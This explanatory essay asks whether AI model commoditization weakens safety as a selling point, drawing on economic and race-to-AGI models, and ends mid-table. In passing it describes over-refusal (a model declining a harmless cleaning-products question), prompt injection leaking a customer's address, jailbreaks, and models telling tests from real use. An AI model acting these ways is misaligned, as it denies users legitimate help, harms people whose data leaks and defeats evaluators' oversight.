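# Does the commoditization of AI models erode safety as a selling point?

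## What it means for AI models to be commodities and for safety to sell

Commoditization happens when rival products become so alike that buyers choose mainly on price, as with wheat and memory chips. *Up the Stack*, a 2026 essay by Narayanan and Kapur on who will profit from AI, traces the argument that AI models are being commoditized back to at least a leaked Google document from 2023. Commoditization matters for safety because AI companies spend money and time making their models safer. If customers can easily replace one company's model with another's, safety may decide which one they choose, or it may be an expense that a cheaper, less careful rival avoids.

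### A shop with a chatbot

Suppose an online shop has a chatbot that answers customers' questions about orders and refunds. The shop rents the language model behind the bot from a provider through an application programming interface (API). The shop's software sends text to the provider's computers, which send back a reply. Each request includes a prompt, the standing instructions written by the shop's engineers on refund rules, tone and how to handle angry customers. The shop pays by the token, a unit of text usually a little shorter than a word. The provider's margin is the price of a token minus the cost of supplying one more.

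The shop could switch to a rival provider or to an open-weight model. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that turn an input into an output, for anyone to download. If the shop runs such a model on hardware it controls, it has a local model, and no AI company handles its customers' messages any more. The shop's switching cost is the money, time or performance it loses by changing supplier.

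Real firms look a lot like this. Airbnb built its customer service agent on 13 models. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relies heavily on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, because it is good and "also fast and cheap" (Lung, 2025, *Chesky says OpenAI tools not ready for ChatGPT tie-up with Airbnb app*). Airbnb also used OpenAI's latest models, but not much in production. Intercom, which sells customer support software, was spending $250,000 a month on a single summarization task with OpenAI's GPT before it switched to a small Qwen model trained further for that task (Bronsdon, 2026, *How Intercom Cut $250K/Month by Ditching GPT for Qwen*). The bank Revolut switched entirely to local models for its programming work and dropped Anthropic's Claude (Hale, 2026, *We were highly skeptical about the cost of AI*). These firms are still unusual. When Kulp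 asked executives about open-weight models in August 2026, many were experimenting with them, but few businesses outside some niches had adopted them (Kulp, 2026, *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*).

### Three claims inside one word

People who call AI models "commoditized" may mean that the models are interchangeable, that switching between them is easy, or that the companies selling them earn thin margins. Often they mean all three, because standard economic theory links them.

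Suppose two providers each spend one cent to run a support conversation and charge three. If their models are the same and customers can switch freely, a provider that cuts its price to 2.9 cents takes every customer. The other then cuts to 2.8, and this continues until the price is near one cent and almost no margin is left. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox. Narayanan and Kapur think the market for AI model output comes unusually close to meeting its conditions, which they say also include similar costs across sellers, no local monopolies and no collusion on price. They expect margins to shrink, though they note that the textbook version describes a single round of competition and leaves out switching costs.

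However, each of the three can happen without the others. Switching between two equally good models looks easy in principle. Google's *OpenAI compatibility* guide says developers can switch an app written for OpenAI to Gemini by changing three lines of code, for the access key, web address and model name. *The Commoditization of LLMs*, a BLOG@CACM post by software engineer Dhiren Navani from the days of GPT-4 and Claude 3, explains that the "query language" is English, so nothing needs translating, whereas a firm that changes its database must move data and rewrite queries.

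That is true of the connection, but much less so of the product built on it. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page describes nearly the same small code change, then warns that a prompt the developer has adjusted extensively is probably tuned to OpenAI's models and may need reworking. According to the page, the compatibility layer also drops a setting that forces the model's output into an exact format, and it ignores most unsupported options without raising an error. A refund request from the shop could then reach the payment system in the wrong form, with nothing in the logs to explain why.

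So the shop has to test, and testing costs money. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) cites research that found that small changes in wording can reverse which of two models does better, even when the meaning stays the same. The paper uses this research to argue that equally capable models can still yield applications of different quality. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes engineers who found the effort "significant" even though they had prepared a set of test questions in advance. Their prompts grew from a few lines to a page.

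Suppose the shop handles 100,000 conversations a month and an identical rival model costs one cent less for each. Switching would save $1,000 a month. If rewriting and retesting take $15,000 of staff time, the move pays for itself after 15 months, which may be too late. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a paper from a company that sells more than a dozen products built on language models, reports that the company has had to replace models roughly every 12 months because providers retire them. Over a 12-month life, the current provider could charge up to 1.25 cents more per conversation than the rival and still keep the shop, which is a healthy margin on an interchangeable product. But retirement also gives the rival an opening, because the shop then has to retest whatever model it picks, so choosing a competitor's adds little extra work.

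Buyers can also switch easily between models that they do not treat as the same. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, changing models takes almost no effort. Yet in mid-2025 closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, handled roughly 80% of the traffic at several times the price of open ones, according to data quoted in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Those customers either saw a difference worth paying for or never compared the models, and both would be unusual for buyers of a commodity.

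A company can have thin margins for reasons unrelated to how its product compares with others. Harvey, a startup that sells AI tools to lawyers, saw its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service) fall from about 50% to minus 50% by June 2026. Constantin (2026), in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*, attributes the fall to the cost of the AI models Harvey was using, and reports that the margin turned positive once Harvey built its own model on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China. The margin would have collapsed even if no customer had considered leaving. Identical products can also stay profitable when computing power is scarce, because a provider that cut its price could not serve the customers it would win, and so has no reason to cut. Narayanan and Kapur expect that scarcity to pass.

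The three can even move in opposite directions. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how open-weight models limit what closed providers can charge even if no customer switches, because customers could. Meanwhile, switching can get harder as tokens get cheaper, because customers store memories, documents and tool connections with one provider. Thin margins leave a company less to spend on safety, while the ease of switching affects how quickly customers can act on what they learn about it. A provider with high margins and locked-in customers can afford a large safety team, but will lose few of those customers if it disbands the team.

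### Who pays when safety fails

"Safety" needs the same treatment, because the shop has quite different reasons to care about different parts of it.

Buyer-protecting safety is safety whose failure hurts the model's buyer. Suppose someone types a message into the shop's support chat that tricks the bot into revealing another person's address, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. The person whose address leaked suffers first, but the shop then faces complaints, lost business and perhaps a lawsuit. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, includes AI developers' own figures showing that the success rate of these attacks has been falling but remains relatively high. A bot that invents a refund policy is another failure of this kind. The shop has a financial reason to want a model that does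 neither.

Buyer-restricting safety is safety that the buyer experiences as a limit, such as a refusal, monitoring of its use, or a release the provider delays for more testing. If the shop sells cleaning products, one of its customers may ask which two must never be mixed, and a cautious model might mistake this for a request to make poison gas and decline to answer. A restriction that is too strict, as in this case, harms the shop, while one that is too loose harms whoever it was meant to protect, which may be the shop itself or a stranger.

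Third-party safety mainly protects people other than the customer. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If such a safeguard fails, the victims are members of the public, and a shop using the model would not notice the failure. Economists call harm to people outside a sale an externality, and Bengio and colleagues list it among the market failures that leave companies with too little incentive to reduce harm. It is also unclear how far the law would make the provider pay, since victims may struggle to trace the harm to a particular design choice.

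Third-party safety often restricts the buyer too, but not always. Filters that scan for weapons questions add computing costs and sometimes block harmless questions. But a developer can remove hazardous virology papers from the training data without affecting a shop that uses the model to answer questions about parcels. The same measure can also help one buyer and restrict another. A filter against abusive language protects the shop's reputation but gets in a crime novelist's way.

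### Where the safeguards sit

Provider-side safeguards run on the provider's own systems. When a customer writes to the bot, an input filter may check the message before it reaches the model, and an output filter may check the answer before it reaches the customer. The provider can also log the traffic, look for patterns of misuse and close an account.

Other safeguards are part of the model. Developers leave dangerous material out of the training data and train the model towards answers that human raters prefer. They also collect jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals, and train the model to resist them. All of these safeguards change the weights, so Bengio and colleagues describe them as "baked into the model parameters".

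When the shop downloads an open-weight model, it gets the refusal behavior trained into the weights, but not the developer's filters, logs or power to close an account. Anyone who has the weights can also train them further and weaken the refusals. The developer cannot recall the file or make users install a repaired version, whereas a provider that finds a flaw in a closed model can fix it for every customer at once.

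The shop can provide some protections itself, such as running its own filter, limiting which records the bot can open, and having an employee approve large refunds. It can keep these when it changes suppliers, though *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* counts a firm's own guardrails among the investments that make switching expensive, since engineers tune them to one model's quirks. A shop that switches to running a model locally will presumably rebuild the protections it needs for itself, but it has no commercial reason to rebuild a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons.

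Running a model locally can even improve one kind of safety that protects buyers, which is data privacy. When committees of the US House of Representatives questioned Airbnb about Qwen, the company responded that an open-source model "does not have access to data", according to a story carried by ArcaMax. This is correct in that customer messages go to whoever runs the model, and downloading the weights sends nothing to the developer. But the response doesn't address flaws in the weights, which whoever downloads them inherits.

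### What would count as safety selling

A differentiator is a feature that wins a seller customers or a higher price because rivals lack it. Safety is a differentiator only if it changes which model a shop buys or how much it pays. For example, the shop might pay two cents per conversation for a model that leaks less data when an equally capable one costs one and a half cents. It might also switch providers for that reason, or turn down a cheaper offer to stay with its current one.

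Some apparent evidence that safety sells is weak. A safe provider with many customers may have won them with a better model, and a customer may stay because leaving would cost $15,000. If every provider offers the same data protection, a customer may still insist on it, but it gives them no reason to prefer one provider over another. A safety floor, a minimum level of safety that every seller must meet, would be designed to have this effect. No provider could undercut the others by going below the floor or charge extra for merely reaching it.

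A provider that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful one. A company's first-mover advantage is the extra market share it keeps because it released first, and its size depends partly on switching costs. If the shop can switch providers in an afternoon, a better-tested model that arrives two months late can still win its business, but the shop can also easily leave a careful provider whose filters annoy it.

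One remaining question is whether easy switching helps or hurts the companies that spend more on safety. Another is whether local models bypass this competition, since anyone who runs the weights on their own machine, for legitimate or criminal purposes, does so without the provider's safeguards.

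## The case that commoditization punishes safety

The worry that competition erodes AI safety is older than ChatGPT. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all listed OpenAI as their affiliation, argued that competition could push AI companies to spend less on safety than the companies themselves would like. But they first gave reasons to expect a market to supply safety on its own.

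### When markets undersupply safety

If a company and its customers both know how dangerous its product is, the customers will refuse to buy it or will pay less for it than for a safer one. Unsafe products also damage a company's reputation and invite lawsuits and regulation. Askell and colleagues accept this, but doubt that these incentives work well enough for AI.

One problem is that customers know little about how safe a model is. A shop that runs a support chatbot can test a new model with a few hundred awkward messages, but it can't inspect the model itself. It could wait to see which models fail, but that only works for failures that can be undone, such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy.

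Providers don't know enough about their own systems either. Askell and colleagues point out that an overconfident company will underinvest in safety without meaning to. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed before release.

Even if buyers had perfect information, there would still be externalities, which Bengio and colleagues list among AI's market failures. Askell and colleagues give the example of a possible brake fault that led Volkswagen to recall more than 8,000 vehicles in 2018 and could have injured pedestrians as well as drivers.

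Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues argue that the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure make companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their own failures. AI companies faced few such rules in 2019. Bengio and colleagues found that most AI risk management was still voluntary in early 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law.

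### Thin margins, lost time and refusals

Commoditization could make this worse by removing the money that pays for safety. In the price war described earlier, two providers with costs of one cent per conversation cut their price from three cents to nearly one. A provider that handles 50 million conversations a month would see its monthly margin fall from $1 million to $50,000 at a price of 1.1 cents. It could afford a safety team costing $300,000 a month before the price war but not after. Filters also add a cost to every request. If they add 0.2 cents to each conversation, a provider that uses them loses money at any price below 1.2 cents, and a rival without them can charge 1.1 cents and take every customer who doesn't value filters.

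Thin margins also leave less money for improving the model, but pessimists argue that safety would suffer most, because a company short of money cuts whatever its customers will miss least. Customers will notice if the model gets worse at writing code, but not if the provider runs fewer tests of whether it helps people make biological weapons. Economists make a related argument that sellers need a premium over cost to make it worthwhile to maintain any quality buyers can't see. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, suggest that companies in a concentrated market may take better account of safety risks, since competition might induce them to deploy faster and invest less in safety research.

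Computing power is limited too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a lab that divides its computing power between serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer. At full speed, half goes to capability and 5% to safety, which leaves 45% for customers. To double the safety share, the lab has to serve customers less or improve its models more slowly. But in Gan's scenario, a larger safety share helps much less than a slower pace. If every racing lab had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. If the labs agreed on the pace that was best for them as a group, it would fall to about 4%. Gan takes several inputs, including the 75%, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and doesn't offer them as estimates.

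The time that safety takes may matter more than the money it costs. Suppose each company would rather be first than second, and second than third. If one company cuts its testing to move up, its rivals' prospects worsen, so they cut theirs too. The companies may then finish in much the same order as before, but with riskier products. Askell and colleagues compare this with a price war, which also leaves the companies worse off but mostly benefits their customers. Cutting safety harms the public as well. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, also find that a first-mover advantage can cause premature releases, though in their model firms may instead wait to learn from a rival's experience.

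Some AI company leaders seem to want relief from this competitive pressure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for slower development so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, but that each firm may still think a rival will press ahead if it slows down.

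The remaining argument is about refusals. If the shop's bot wrongly declines one question in a thousand, that makes 100 annoyed customers a month, and the shop will hear from some of them but not from anyone the same caution protected. Askell and colleagues call this kind of sacrifice a performance cost, and give the example of a self-driving car whose speed is limited for safety. When switching is easy, the shop can change providers, or send only the declined questions to a more permissive model. Few customers want help with weapons, and they presumably bring in little money. The provider is tempted to loosen the filter to let through the harmless questions it catches, but this also lets through more of the harmful ones.

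### Newcomers with less to lose

A new company may find it easiest to be permissive, because it has no reputation to protect. *Safety vs. Performance* (2024), by Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, works out how much this helps a newcomer competing with an established company. In the paper, the established company risks damage to its reputation unless its AI model is safe enough, whereas the newcomer can avoid such damage more easily.

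Each company trains a model on data for both performance and safety. The established company must put more weight on safety, so it gets less performance from its data. The newcomer can therefore compete with a dataset that may be significantly smaller. The established company cannot easily restore its lead by collecting more data, because in this setting improvement slows once a dataset is large.

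The mathematics is for linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of inputs to data and is far simpler than a language model. But if the result carries over to language models, pressure on the best-known companies to be safe makes it easier for others to enter, which gives customers more substitutes. The result fits the pessimistic case a little awkwardly, because it depends on someone punishing established companies for unsafe models. A newcomer that does well will also acquire a reputation, which gives it a reason to be careful.

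### Why more firms might mean more risk

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds humans at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe but delays its arrival. If more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed and catastrophe becomes more likely.

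A toy version, much simpler than their model, can show why. Suppose *N* firms have equal budgets, and each firm *i* spends a share *x* of its budget on speed and the rest on safety. Its chance of winning is its part of all the money spent on speed. If it wins, the chance of catastrophe equals the share it spent on speed, so a firm that spent 20% on speed brings a 20% risk. The winner gets *V* if there is no catastrophe. A catastrophe costs every firm *D*, whichever firm caused it. Firm *i* can then expect

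$$U_i = \frac{x_i(1-x_i)V - D\sum_j x_j^2}{\sum_j x_j}$$

If each firm makes its best choice given what the others do, they all end up spending the same share on speed:

$$x = \frac{(N-1)V}{(2N-1)V + ND}$$

When *V* and *D* are both 100, two firms spend 20% each on speed, three spend 25% and five spend about 29%. The share rises because a firm has more to gain from speeding up in a crowded race. With two firms, each already accounts for half of all spending on speed, so spending 10% more raises its chance of winning by only about 5%. With five firms, the same increase raises that chance by about 8% and adds the same danger if the firm wins.

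Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the number of firms passes a critical level, a firm's expected value from reaching AGI turns from positive to negative, yet the firms race anyway. This could be rational. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 60% whoever wins, with *V* and *D* still at 100. Winning is then worth 40 minus 60, or −20, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But losing is worth −60, because the loser faces the same danger without any chance of the prize. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a catastrophe would hit firms whether they were in the market or not, so "they may as well participate". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar argument, in which the shared catastrophe cancels out when a firm compares moving first with waiting.

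Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, two firms will not race forever if the danger is great enough, and a firm that is ahead can pause until safety research or its rival catches up. The disagreement is mostly about whether stopping helps. In the example above, a firm that drops out still faces a 60% risk because its rival carries on. For Fudenberg and Koh, the risk depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety research, so a leader that pauses also protects itself. They add that pausing is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds.

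One firm's caution might also spread. According to UChicago Harris, if a company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too. In the toy version, suppose one of two firms binds itself to spend 10% on speed instead of 20%. The other firm's best choice is then to cut its own speed spending to about 15%, which still gives it a better chance of winning than before. The chance of catastrophe falls from 20% to 13%, and the cautious firm's expected payoff rises from 20 to 22. The commitment has to be credible, because once the rival has slowed down, the cautious firm would do better by speeding up again.

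However, the rival's payoff rises from 20 to 38, so each firm would rather let the other go first. If a rule held both firms to 10%, each could expect 35 and the risk would fall to 10%. Gan also finds that a single lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. Gan adds that, depending on how the prize is structured, rivals may not reinforce the restraint at all.

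The result about the number of firms is less secure. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, had found roughly the opposite a year before he co-wrote the paper on AGI. In this earlier model there is no budget to divide. Each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology, and the loosest choice sets the risk for everyone. A player's expected payoff is

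$$U_i = [1-F(x_{\max})]\,\frac{x_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j x_j^{\alpha}}\,\pi_i - F(x_{\max})$$

Here *x* is how loose a player's restrictions are, *F* is the chance of catastrophe at the loosest level anyone chooses, and π is the value of winning when the harm from a catastrophe is set to 1. The exponent α measures how decisive an advantage is. If α is near zero, everyone has about the same chance of winning, and if it is very large, the strongest player almost certainly wins.

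A single developer would be fairly careful in this model. Recklessness is worst with two developers and declines as more join, at least when they value winning much less than they fear catastrophe. With more developers, slightly relaxing safety precautions is less likely to change who wins. It's therefore hard to say from theory alone whether an AI market with ten sellers would be more dangerous than one with three.

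### If being first is worth little

In all the race models, the winner gets a prize. But in a commodity market, the first company to release a model may have only a few weeks before others offer something just as good. Askell and colleagues anticipated this objection. They accept that companies are less likely to race to the bottom if moving first brings little advantage, and describe their paper as an analysis of "more pessimistic scenarios".

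In the toy version, if *V* falls from 100 to 10 while the loss from a catastrophe stays at 100, two firms devote about 4% to speed instead of 20%, and five firms devote about 7% instead of 29%. Adding firms still increases the risk, but not by much.

Gan's results support the same conclusion. In the main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months. Removing the contest for the prize, while each lab still ignores the danger it creates for the others, eliminates more than 90% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule. That share falls to 69% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% rather than 75%. In both cases, removing the contest eliminates a smaller share if the labs have already started to take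 the danger to others into account.

Gan also considers an ideal form of open source, in which every lab immediately publishes what it learns about capabilities. No lab can get ahead, so all of them slow to the coordinated pace without anyone forcing them. This is about as far as commoditization could go, and it makes the labs safer. In practice, though, labs release their work after a delay and keep some research private.

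The claim that testing loses sales is therefore the weakest part of the pessimistic case. Suppose 1,000 shops each bring a provider a margin of $500 a month, and all of them switch to a rival while the provider spends two extra months on testing. If switching costs keep them there for a year, the provider loses $6 million. If they return as soon as its model is ready, it loses $1 million, or $100,000 if commoditization has also cut the margin to $50.

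That calculation assumes that buyers have little reason to care which model is slightly better. If the models differ but are easy to swap, the shops may switch every time a new one takes the lead. Each lead is then worth less, but more customers respond to it. In Polborn's model, every player drops all restrictions if an advantage is decisive enough, even when the prize is trivial compared with the catastrophe. Askell and colleagues similarly warn that companies may be in a perpetual race to stay ahead, and that the incentive to speed up may be especially strong when the gap between them is small. So the time pressure fades only if the models are interchangeable, and it could persist if they are only easy to swap.

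It is also possible that chatbots are a commodity but AGI isn't. A company might sell tokens at close to cost while expecting an enormous reward for being first to a much more powerful system. The labs in Gan's model care only about that reward, not about income from customers. For companies like these, low prices would reduce the money they have to compete with, but not the reward.

Even then, it isn't clear that less money makes the outcome more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on the risk of catastrophe once it arrives depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because developers can spend more on safety as well as on capability. Thin margins would therefore increase the danger in a market below the critical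 number and reduce it in a market above. This complicates the argument about money for catastrophic risks, but it matters less for ordinary products, where a filter that adds 0.2 cents to each conversation is a disadvantage whether or not anyone is racing to AGI.

The argument about refusals doesn't depend on an advantage from being first. A provider that arrives last, with a model no better than anyone else's, can still win the shop's business if its bot answers the question about cleaning products. *Safety vs. Performance* is also about a late arrival, a company entering a market that another company already holds. The more alike the models are in other ways, the more a customer choosing between them will notice a difference in refusals.

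## The case that easy switching rewards safety

When switching is easy, customers can leave a careless provider as quickly as a cautious one, so a provider loses more by being worse at something they care about. Suppose a shop's bot sometimes reveals customers' addresses, which costs the shop $3,000 a month in complaints and compensation, and an equally capable rival model would halve that cost. If switching costs $15,000, the shop needs ten months to earn the money back and may put up with the leaks. If switching costs $500, it needs only ten days.

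### The race to the top

Dario Amodei's argument for a "race to the top" is about changing how rivals behave as well as winning customers. He thinks nobody can stop AI from advancing, but people can influence how it happens. "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it," he wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). Because a company that stayed out of the competition would have little influence over it, Amodei thinks a careful company has to compete, and sometimes lead, while showing that it can do so safely. Regulators, among others, then put pressure on its rivals to follow. He has acknowledged that a company can't really fight the market directly, so he hopes to change what the market rewards.

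One of Amodei's examples is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. A bank that has to explain why it refused a loan might pay more for a model whose reasoning it can inspect. He wrote that Anthropic would try to turn its interpretability research into a commercial advantage with customers like this, and that competitors who disliked the idea should invest more in interpretability themselves.

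This argument only works if customers can move to the safer product and rivals can copy it. But if both happen quickly, the company that went first doesn't gain much. Suppose a safety feature costs $10 million to develop and brings in an extra $2 million a month until rivals match it. The company makes $14 million if they take a year but loses $4 million if they take three months. Commoditization makes it less valuable to be first with a safety feature, just as it does with a more capable model. A company that wants its rivals to copy it may accept the loss, but then conviction is motivating the investment rather than any reward from the market.

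The commercial argument is that businesses want models they can trust, and that safety work produces them. An article in the technology news outlet VentureBeat claims that companies choose Anthropic's Claude because it is more predictable than its rivals, not because it is smarter. According to the article, the tools Anthropic uses to look for deception inside a model also catch inconsistent behavior, and its written principles let customers check what is supposed to guide the model. The article contrasts this with an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew within days because it made the model too flattering. The flattery annoyed individual users, but it disrupted businesses that had built standard procedures around the model. Kahn, in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, also credits the company's focus on safety with helping it win large corporate customers.

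Surveys and spending data can test whether buyers pay for safety, but the answer also depends on what "safety" means. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has said that "no one says 'we want a less safe product'" (Briefly, *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*). Customers surely don't want leaks or invented refund policies, but they do ask for fewer refusals and for powerful models sooner. Anthropic suffered commercially when it withheld its Mythos model, according to a summary of a Bloomberg interview with Dario Amodei, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

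### When customers pay for accidents

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how much safety the commercial version would produce. In the paper's example, competing travel agencies all use one provider's model in their support bots. A bot might give a traveler unqualified legal advice about canceling a booking, and the agency would then face a fine or damage to its reputation. Tsoy assumes that only the agencies suffer these consequences, so the provider isn't liable and its reputation is unharmed. The provider has a reason to make the model safer only because the agencies will pay more for a safer one.

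The game proceeds in four steps:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each agency bargains separately with the provider over its fee.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add for its own bot.
4. The agencies compete for travelers by deciding how much to sell.

Everyone knows what happened in the earlier steps, so the agencies know how safe the model is when they bargain. Tsoy measures safety training by the number of examples in it. If *K* is an agency's total, including what the provider supplied, then the agency's cost for each unit it sells is

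$$c = a + \frac{b}{K^{\beta}}$$

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and *b*, the accident penalty, measures how much imperfect training adds to that cost. The exponent β measures how quickly accidents become rarer as the number of examples grows. The provider's examples count for less than the agency's own because they are less relevant to the agency's business.

An agency keeps adding examples until the next one would cost more than it saves. This brings its total to

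$$k = \left(\frac{\beta b A}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

where *A* measures how much profit the agency loses when its unit cost rises, and λ is the price of one example. If β is 0.5 and *bA*/λ is 1,000, *k* is 500 to the power of two-thirds, or about 63. If the accident penalty doubles, *k* rises to 100. Accidents then become about a fifth less frequent, since each additional example helps less than the one before. If the provider's training is already worth 40 examples to the agency, the agency adds 23. If it is worth 80, the agency adds none and its total is 80.

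Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximize their combined profits, because each gains partly by taking business from the others. Suppose there are five agencies whose services are close substitutes, rated 0.8 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If each chooses a level of 63, the level that would maximize the industry's profits is about 26. However, more competition doesn't always increase safety. With ten agencies instead of five, each would choose about 45, because each would sell less and have less to lose from accidents.

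### Why the provider may still do too little

The provider pays for all of its safety training but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose further training would cost it $6,000 and save ten agencies $1,000 each. If the provider can capture only half of those savings through higher fees, it would earn $5,000, less than the cost, so it doesn't do the training. The agencies would have paid the $6,000 between them, but each negotiates alone, and only after the provider has decided how much to spend.

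Tsoy also finds that providers invest more in safety when they charge a flat subscription than when they charge per token. A per-token fee, unlike a subscription, leads the agencies to use the model less. The shop in the earlier examples pays per token.

Travelers can get an equally safe bot even if the provider underinvests. As long as the agencies are adding their own examples, they make up the difference and the total stays at 63, though they pay more than they needed to. The bot is less safe only if a better-rewarded provider would have supplied more than 63 examples by itself.

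### Lower fees, same safety

In an appendix, Tsoy considers what happens if the agencies could use another provider or an open-weight model. An agency that can go elsewhere can negotiate a lower fee. But further safety training would still save it the same amount, so the provider can still get the same increase in its fee for doing it. Fees therefore fall while safety investment stays the same.

This directly challenges the argument that thin margins leave no money for safety. In the earlier price war example, a provider's monthly margin fell to $50,000 and it could no longer afford a safety team costing $300,000, but the example assumed the team brought in no revenue. If the team's work let the provider charge customers $400,000 more in total, dismissing the team would make the provider poorer. So the two sides disagree more about whether customers will pay for the kind of safety in question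 than about how low margins will go.

However, Tsoy's result depends on switching being somewhat difficult. With no obstacles, a price war would drive all but one provider out of the market, so Tsoy assumes some friction, such as the money an agency has spent on adapting its systems to one model. The paper therefore supports the claim that having alternatives needn't reduce safety while the provider's fees still cover its costs, which is weaker than the claim that *easy* switching rewards safety.

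This condition can be hard to meet when a new provider could enter the market. Tsoy supposes that a newcomer could match the existing provider's safety training but would need to recover the whole cost from the one agency it wins, while the existing provider can spread the same cost over all its customers. With flat fees and equal bargaining power, the existing provider makes a profit only if it has at least three customers, so one that serves a small niche might not survive.

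The result for open-weight models also holds only while agencies could switch to them but haven't. An agency that switches loses the benefit of the provider's later training. If its total was 80 because of the provider, it would fall back to 63, the level the agency finds worth paying for on its own.

More importantly, the paper covers only accidents whose costs fall on the buyer. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks and studies smaller errors that become rarer in a predictable way as training data grows. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the travel agency using the same model pays nothing, so *b* is zero for that risk. The formula then suggests that *k* is zero too, however many providers there are and however easily customers can switch.

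Tsoy also assumes that more safety training never makes the model less useful, which rules out the shop's complaint about refusals. Tsoy further assumes that the agencies know how often accidents will happen, whereas Askell and colleagues doubted the market partly because customers lack such knowledge. This second assumption is reasonable for common errors, which show up in an agency's complaints, but much less so for rare ones.

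### Rules and liability

Tsoy uses the same model to study regulation and assumes that regulators can enforce their rules perfectly. If a rule requires every bot to have at least 50 examples' worth of safety training, nothing changes, because the agencies already reach 63. If the minimum is 100, the provider invests at least as much as before and the agencies supply the rest. If regulators instead set a minimum for the provider's own model, the agencies may cut back on their safety training, but the total never falls. In both cases, too strict a rule could make agencies stop using the model or the provider leave the market. Tsoy contrasts this with a model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, in which weak safety regulation can make the product less safe.

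Another option is to subsidize the provider's safety training. This would help because the ten agencies can't organize a joint payment, but it requires public money.

Tsoy finds that the effect of provider liability on safety depends on where the liability comes from. If the law makes the provider pay part of a fine that the agencies would otherwise have paid, the provider raises its fees and safety stays the same. But liability for harm that nobody currently pays for raises the accident penalty, so it could give companies a reason to prevent harm to third parties, where the penalty would otherwise be zero. If training can't prevent most of the accidents, however, the new costs mainly make the business less profitable, and safety investment may fall.

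### A smaller reward for releasing first

Easy switching might also give companies more time to test, by reducing the advantage of releasing first. Choi and colleagues list switching costs among the sources of first-mover advantage. An AI agent that has learned a customer's habits and preferences is hard to replace, because the customer would lose that personalization and might have to adapt other software too.

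In their model, two companies each have a new AI system that may be unsafe. Each can release it now, or test it first and release it one period later if the test finds no problem. A company that releases now learns whether its system is safe and withdraws it after one period if it isn't. If only one company releases early and its system is safe, that company keeps more than half of the market when the other releases its own.

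Suppose that a company with the market to itself earns $400 million per period from a safe system, and that an unsafe system costs it $1 billion in liability. Each system has a 30% chance of being unsafe. Testing catches every unsafe system, and profits in the two periods count equally. The two companies use similar methods, so their risks have a correlation of 0.5. The chance that both systems are safe is 59.5%, compared with 49% if the risks were independent.

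If one company releases now while its rival waits, it can expect to lose $20 million in the first period. It has a 70% chance of earning $400 million, which is worth $280 million on average, and a 30% chance of paying $1 billion, which costs $300 million on average. But it also gets a head start. If the first mover keeps 70% of the market rather than half, it earns an extra $80 million in the second period when both systems are safe, or $47.6 million on average. This exceeds the $20 million loss, so early release is profitable. If the first mover keeps only 55%, the head start is worth $11.9 million on average, and the company does better to wait.

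The following table shows one company's expected profit over both periods, in millions of dollars.

| Share the first mover keeps | The company's choice | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Release early | 189 | 151 |
| 70% | Wait | 161 | 113 |
| 55% | Release early | 153 | 151 |
| 55% | Wait | 161 | 149 |

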